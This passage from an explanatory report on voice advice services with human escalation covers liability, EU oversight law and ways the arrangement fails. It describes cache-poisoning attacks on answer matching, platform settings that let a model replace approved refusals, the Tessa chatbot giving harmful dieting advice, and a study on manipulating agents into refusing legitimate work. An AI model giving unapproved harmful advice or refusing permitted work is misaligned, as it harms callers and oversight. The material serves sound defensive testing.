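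The rule works only if editors record the facts in separate fields, because software can detect an empty field more easily than a sentence missing from a paragraph. An empty field has to mean "unknown". If a product needs no re-entry period, the agronomist should enter "none required", so that nobody mistakes an oversight for a decision.

The software can confirm that a dose is present but not that it is correct. If an editor types 50 millilitres instead of 15, the software will still accept the text. A second person should therefore compare each figure with the product's current label, and a Twi speaker should listen to the finished recording and write down the numbers. Nobody has yet measured how often the rule blocks a useful answer or how many errors get past it.

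A farm service needs an urgency check too. A farmer who says "I sprayed this morning and now I can't stop vomiting" may also name the product, and his words could closely match the text on its dosage. He needs medical help, which an extension officer isn't qualified to give. The emergency message should send him to a hospital or a poison centre, and a clinician rather than an agronomist should write it.

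### Who answers for the assistant in law

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

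British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

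The decision concerned a text chatbot and a small claim, and it doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could still apply to approved answers. The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which covers misleading statements as well as false ones. If a company reads out an accurate answer to a different question from the one the caller asked, the answer's accuracy may therefore not protect the company. A link or disclaimer is also weak protection if the caller had good reason to rely on the answer.

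The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems only, and gives duties to both the developer (Article 14) and the organisation that uses the system (Article 26). High-risk systems include software that classifies emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency. An urgency model on a European emergency health line would therefore probably qualify, but a general farm advice line probably wouldn't. Some medical devices that contain AI also count as high-risk, if an outside body has to assess them.

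The two articles were due to take effect for the first high-risk systems in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Other European rules give customers a right to reach a person, whether or not the system is high-risk.

| Rule | What it requires | What it covers | Applies from |
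|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it | High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | High-risk AI systems | The same dates |
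| Directive 2023/2673 | A consumer can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards | Financial services sold at a distance, when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots | 19 June 2026 |
| Spain's customer service law of 2025 | A customer can ask for a person, and the company can't rely only on automated replies | Large companies, and providers of basic services such as energy and transport | Late December 2026, after a year to adapt |

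Article 26 comes closest to the arrangement in which an officer is responsible for each question, but it requires less. A hospital could comply by training a team to supervise its triage software without naming anyone to answer a particular patient. The article does require supervisors to have authority, so a nurse who can see that the software has misjudged a call but needs a manager's permission to send an ambulance wouldn't meet the standard.

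These European rules don't protect a cocoa farmer using AgriVoice in Ghana or a mother using PROMPTS in Kenya. Whether either of them can reach a person depends on local law and on what the service has promised.

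## How can the arrangement be attacked or fail unnoticed?

A service can promise that a person will take the questions its assistant can't answer, then stop providing that person without anyone deciding to. The software may start answering questions it should refuse, or refused questions may go to an officer who left months ago. An attacker or a single setting on the platform that runs the assistant could cause some of these failures.

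### Settings that replace the refusal

In Dialogflow CX, a designer can tick a box that lets a language model respond whenever a no-match event occurs. According to Google Cloud, the platform then uses the scripted reply only if generation fails, for example because the generated text contains a banned phrase. The refusal the agronomist approved would still be in the settings, but Kwaku would rarely hear it. Even if the system still created a case, he wouldn't know that Abena Owusu had his question, and he might act on the model's advice before she replied.

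The order of steps in Voiceflow, another platform for building assistants, can lead to a similar result. According to Voiceflow's *No Match handling*, an assistant that can't match a request first uses the no-match reply for that point in the conversation, if the designer has written one. Next it tries to answer from a knowledge base, a collection of documents that the team has supplied. It gives the global no-match reply only if that fails too, so a refusal placed there comes last. Even if the knowledge base contains only approved texts, the model may reword them or answer Kwaku's question from the text on black pod.

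Writing a refusal for each point in the conversation only postpones the problem. With two refusals, the assistant gives one after the first failure and the other after the second, then tries the knowledge base on the third. A tester who asks only once hears the right refusal and doesn't discover that a farmer who keeps trying gets a generated answer.

According to Voiceflow's documentation in August 2025, designers couldn't turn this step off. In Voiceflow's *Behaviour*, from May 2026, the global reply still comes after the knowledge base, and designers can choose scripted or generated wording for it. Voiceflow has recommended scripted wording to teams that want to stay within their own content, but this choice doesn't affect steps that query a language model directly.

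According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio also tries a generated answer before its Fallback topic, which tries to reach a person. One Microsoft support article covers agents that never use their reply for unknown questions because they answer from the model's general knowledge instead. The article's fix is to turn off one setting.

A supplier can also change the settings. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes Tessa, a chatbot that its designers had limited to prewritten responses. Cass, the company that ran it, added generated answers in a 2022 upgrade. In May 2023, a woman who had struggled with an eating disorder tried Tessa, and it advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. The National Eating Disorders Association, which had promoted the chatbot, took it down within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots. The association says Cass never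 told it about the change, while Cass says the contract covered it.

They also disagreed about an earlier complaint that Tessa had recommended "healthy" snacks. Cass said this text was prewritten, but a psychologist who helped lead the original design denied that her team had written it. A log with the identifier and version of every text would have settled the question.

To test for these faults, staff should contact the live service, since a test copy may have different settings. They should ask questions that no approved text answers and compare each reply, word for word, with the approved refusal. Even a polite refusal is a failure if the wording differs, because that means a model wrote it. Staff also need to repeat each question until they have used up the scripted replies. They need to do this at every point where a caller can speak, because Dialogflow has separate settings for individual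 no-match events. They should rerun the tests on a schedule as well as after announced updates, because a supplier may update the service without announcing it.

A stronger safeguard is to have the component that sends audio to the caller accept only the identifiers of approved recordings, so that it cannot play generated advice or any other generated text. The refusal would then have to be a fixed phrase, which is less helpful than a summary of the caller's question.

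### Planted answers and ordinary near-misses

Someone can also attack the matching. A semantic cache saves the answers it generates, so anyone who can ask a question can add an entry. An attacker can store a bad answer under a question that resembles one other people ask, and the cache then returns that answer to those people.

Zhang and colleagues built a defence that looks for suspicious extra text in stored questions. It rejects a match if removing part of the stored question makes it fit the new one better and the removed part seems to have influenced the answer. In a test on about 2,400 planted entries, with the defence set to reject about 5% of valid matches, it blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of the entries, depending on the type of attack. The type that was hardest to block succeeded 30.0% of the time without the defence and 0.6% with it. For the other two types, success fell from 80.2% to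 2.6% and from 91.6% to 1.4%.

Raising the similarity threshold until it rejected as many valid matches blocked only 24% of the hardest type. A language model acting as judge blocked 72% but took over four seconds per match. In separate tests with attackers who adapted to the defence, the most successful method worked 8.7% of the time.

A library that only reviewers can write to removes this route, because asking a question adds nothing to it. An attacker would need a reviewer's account, which is a good reason to require two people to release a text. Callers' words can still get in indirectly. Microsoft advises teams to study questions that reached the Fallback topic and add phrases from them to existing topics. If software did this automatically, it might attach "pale fibres" to the black pod text and turn one near-miss into a permanent fault. A person should approve each new phrase as carefully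 as a new text.

Near-misses also happen without an attacker, because a question that a text doesn't answer can still score higher than one it does. Zhang and colleagues also replayed 63,796 real chatbot prompts with no attacker involved. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of the matches were valid by the benchmark's labels. Their defence against planted answers rejected 30.6% of the matches, most of them invalid, but these figures imply that nearly four in five of the matches it let through were still invalid. A service with such a defence therefore still needs a verifier.

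*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) found that outsiders can also manipulate AI agents into refusing legitimate work, and that telling agents to be cautious can make this easier.

### Flooding the officer with questions

An attacker can harm the service by asking many questions that the library can't answer, even without fooling the matcher, because each correct refusal makes work for the officer.

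In the earlier staffing example, an officer with 72 escalations a day, at six minutes each, has 48 minutes to spare. Eight more questions would fill that time, and one person could record them in a few minutes. If someone sends 40 voice notes just before 20 farmers send one each, and the officer answers in order of arrival, she reaches the first farmer after four hours and the last after nearly six. A radio programme about a new cocoa disease could cause the same backlog without anyone intending harm.

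The obvious defence is a rate limit, such as three escalated questions per phone number per day. It would stop the person with 40 voice notes, but it could also shut out a family that shares a phone or a cooperative leader who asks on behalf of her neighbours. The callers whom the recogniser serves worst would also lose access to a person soonest. If the system refuses 80% of questions in one dialect and 40% in another, speakers of the first reach the limit after about four questions and speakers of the second after seven or eight.

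It is better to limit how much of the officer's time one caller can take at once. The system can group notes from the same number into one case if they concern the same problem, then put every caller's first case ahead of anyone's second. In the example, the last of the 20 farmers would wait two hours at most, because only one of the 40 notes could come before the farmers' questions. The drawback is that honest callers with several different problems wait longer for their later answers.

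Someone with many phone numbers can get around this rule. The manager then needs an alarm for a sudden rise in escalations, extra staff to call on and a way to change the reply times the assistant promises. The urgency check should apply to every message, however many a caller has sent.

### Scores that change after an update

The scores can change even when the approved texts and the threshold stay the same, because the service or a supplier has replaced the model that produces the embeddings. Two embeddings of the same text by the same model would have a similarity of 1. *IVF-TQ* (2026) compared embeddings of the same passages from different models and found a similarity of 0.51 after a change to a closely related model and 0.24 after a bigger change.

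Suppose a supplier changes the model that embeds callers' questions, but the library keeps the embeddings made by the old model. A farmer who repeated a stored question word for word might score 0.51 and get a refusal. The service would refuse almost everyone, and this would look like caution.

The repair is to embed the whole library again. For a million texts, this takes the service offline for a long time, so *Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes temporarily converting between the old and new embeddings, though this loses some matches. A library of 200 texts hardly needs this shortcut.

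Even then, the old threshold may be wrong. If the new model raises the score of the earlier spraying question from 0.93 to 0.97, a threshold of 0.95 no longer rejects the match. A new recogniser can have a similar effect if it makes fluent mistakes where the old one produced visibly broken words.

A language model can also change without notice if its supplier replaces it. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations that faces this risk because it uses a language model as a judge. After every run, the system stores figures such as the mean and median scores and compares them with baselines from two periods.

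A farm service could do this with 50 fixed recordings. Each night, it would play them through the recogniser, matcher and verifier and compare the scores with the previous night's to catch sudden changes, and with those at launch to catch slow drift. If the median score rises from 0.84 to 0.90, somebody should investigate even if every answer is still right. The test has to start from audio, since typed questions would bypass the recogniser.

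A backup model needs to pass the same tests as the model it replaces. Voiceflow lets designers switch to another company's model during an outage and warns that an assistant can behave very differently afterwards. If a backup verifier has not passed the tests, the service should refuse to answer and send the question to the named person until the usual verifier returns.

### Queues that nobody watches

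The reassignment rules help only if the system knows that an officer has left. Otherwise cases can pile up unseen.

VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, shows how long this can last. When doctors sent orders to locations that a hospital's new records software couldn't match, the software put the orders in a separate queue, but they looked complete to the doctors. More than 11,000 orders went there between October 2020 and June 2021. A clinical review found 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one major case, a homeless man at risk of suicide never got his follow-up appointment and later needed hospital care.

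In June 2022, an official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning. One hospital leader also described staff burnout from watching the queue in "a constant state of hypervigilance".

An unwatched queue doesn't always cause harm. The defence department's health agency didn't monitor its unknown queue because it didn't believe patients were affected. DoD OIG (2025), the department's inspector general, examined 110 scheduling requests. It found no missed care in 106 and couldn't verify the other four, but the agency couldn't have known this without checking.

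A farm service can use software for most of the checking. Every night, the software should compare the owners of open cases with the current staff list and alert the manager if an owner is not on it. It can also run the earlier check that every new case appears on an officer's list. The manager should count open cases directly in the database, because a summary may leave out a queue that nobody is watching.

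### Alerts that never arrive

On 18 September 2025, a network upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus cut off emergency calls in several states. The news agency AAP reported that 455 of 605 calls failed, and Optus and its contractor took 13 hours to understand the problem. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reported that the outage was linked to two deaths.

Optus had received warnings, but staff put early alerts down to the upgrade itself, and a call centre didn't pass on complaints from five people whose emergency calls had failed. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, according to RNZ, so a figure for all calls could have looked normal while most emergency calls were failing. A farm service has the same weakness if it monitors total calls without tracking refused calls separately.

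Another fault was that Optus emailed its notices to an old government address (Optus, 2025). Four days later, the department asked Optus to use the new address, which the department said it had already supplied. In the notices, Optus also put the number of affected calls at 10.

The system should also send a test alert each morning by the same route as a real one, and the officer should confirm it. If no confirmation arrives, a separate system should phone the manager. The manager should also get a short daily message that the check ran, because otherwise they couldn't tell a broken alarm from one with nothing to report.

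### Lowering the threshold to clear a backlog

An officer with 200 unanswered questions has a strong reason to want fewer refusals, and somebody can reduce them just by lowering the threshold. In the earlier example of a service with 400 questions a day, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 would save 80 escalations a day but raise wrong answers from about 3 a day to 12. Everyone could see the shorter queue, but the farmers who got the extra wrong answers wouldn't know they were wrong.

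Official advice can add to the pressure to lower the threshold. Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio aims to improve "deflection", meaning fewer questions reach staff. It recommends better phrases rather than a lower threshold, but a manager with a deflection target may see little difference between the two.

Changing a threshold should take two people and leave a record, just as changing an approved text does. The software can run the near-miss tests automatically and block the change if the system accepts a question it used to refuse correctly. The manager also needs permitted ways to deal with a backlog, such as borrowing an officer or promising later replies, because otherwise staff will look for ways around the control.

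### Planted questions that must end in a human reply

Each of these checks covers one part of the service, but a planted question tests the whole route. A tester calls as a farmer would, asks something the library can't answer and waits for a person to reply. The test passes only if the tester hears a proper answer by the promised time, whatever the log records.

| What the tester does | What should happen | Faults it can reveal |
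|---|---|---|
| Asks about a problem that no text covers | The approved refusal, then a reply from the named officer | Missing owner, lost case, failed delivery |
| Asks the same thing three times | The approved refusal, with no generated advice | A fallback that starts after the scripted replies run out |
| Changes one detail of an answerable question | Refusal and escalation | Lower threshold, shifted scores |
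| Asks a question the library covers | The right text, word for word | False refusals after an update |
| Arranges for the officer to ignore a case | The deputy takes over, then the manager | Broken alerts or reassignment |

One test question a day would probably reveal a complete breakdown within a day or two, but a partial one could take much longer to find. If the system loses one case in ten at random, a week of daily tests has a 48% chance of missing the fault (0.9⁷), and it takes 28 days of testing to reduce that chance to about 5%. If the fault affects only one of ten districts, testing a different district each day will find it within ten days. Some tests should run in the evening or on a holiday, when the rota is most likely to be wrong.

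The tests take six minutes of an eight-hour day, which is a quarter of the spare time of an officer at 95% load. Staff should know that the service plants test questions but not which ones they are, because they may answer a known test faster than they would answer a farmer. The system can tell them after they reply. It should also leave the tests out of its content statistics, or the editors may write a text for a problem that no farmer has.

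Like the test set, the planted questions need rechecking whenever the library changes. Emergency tests need more care, because a false report could divert an ambulance from someone who needs it. The service can agree with the ambulance company on a test that stops before a vehicle leaves, or rehearse the handover without using the live line. Australia's government held such a rehearsal a month after the Optus outage. The Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025) describes a simulated outage in which ministers, officials and telephone companies looked for gaps in their emergency response.
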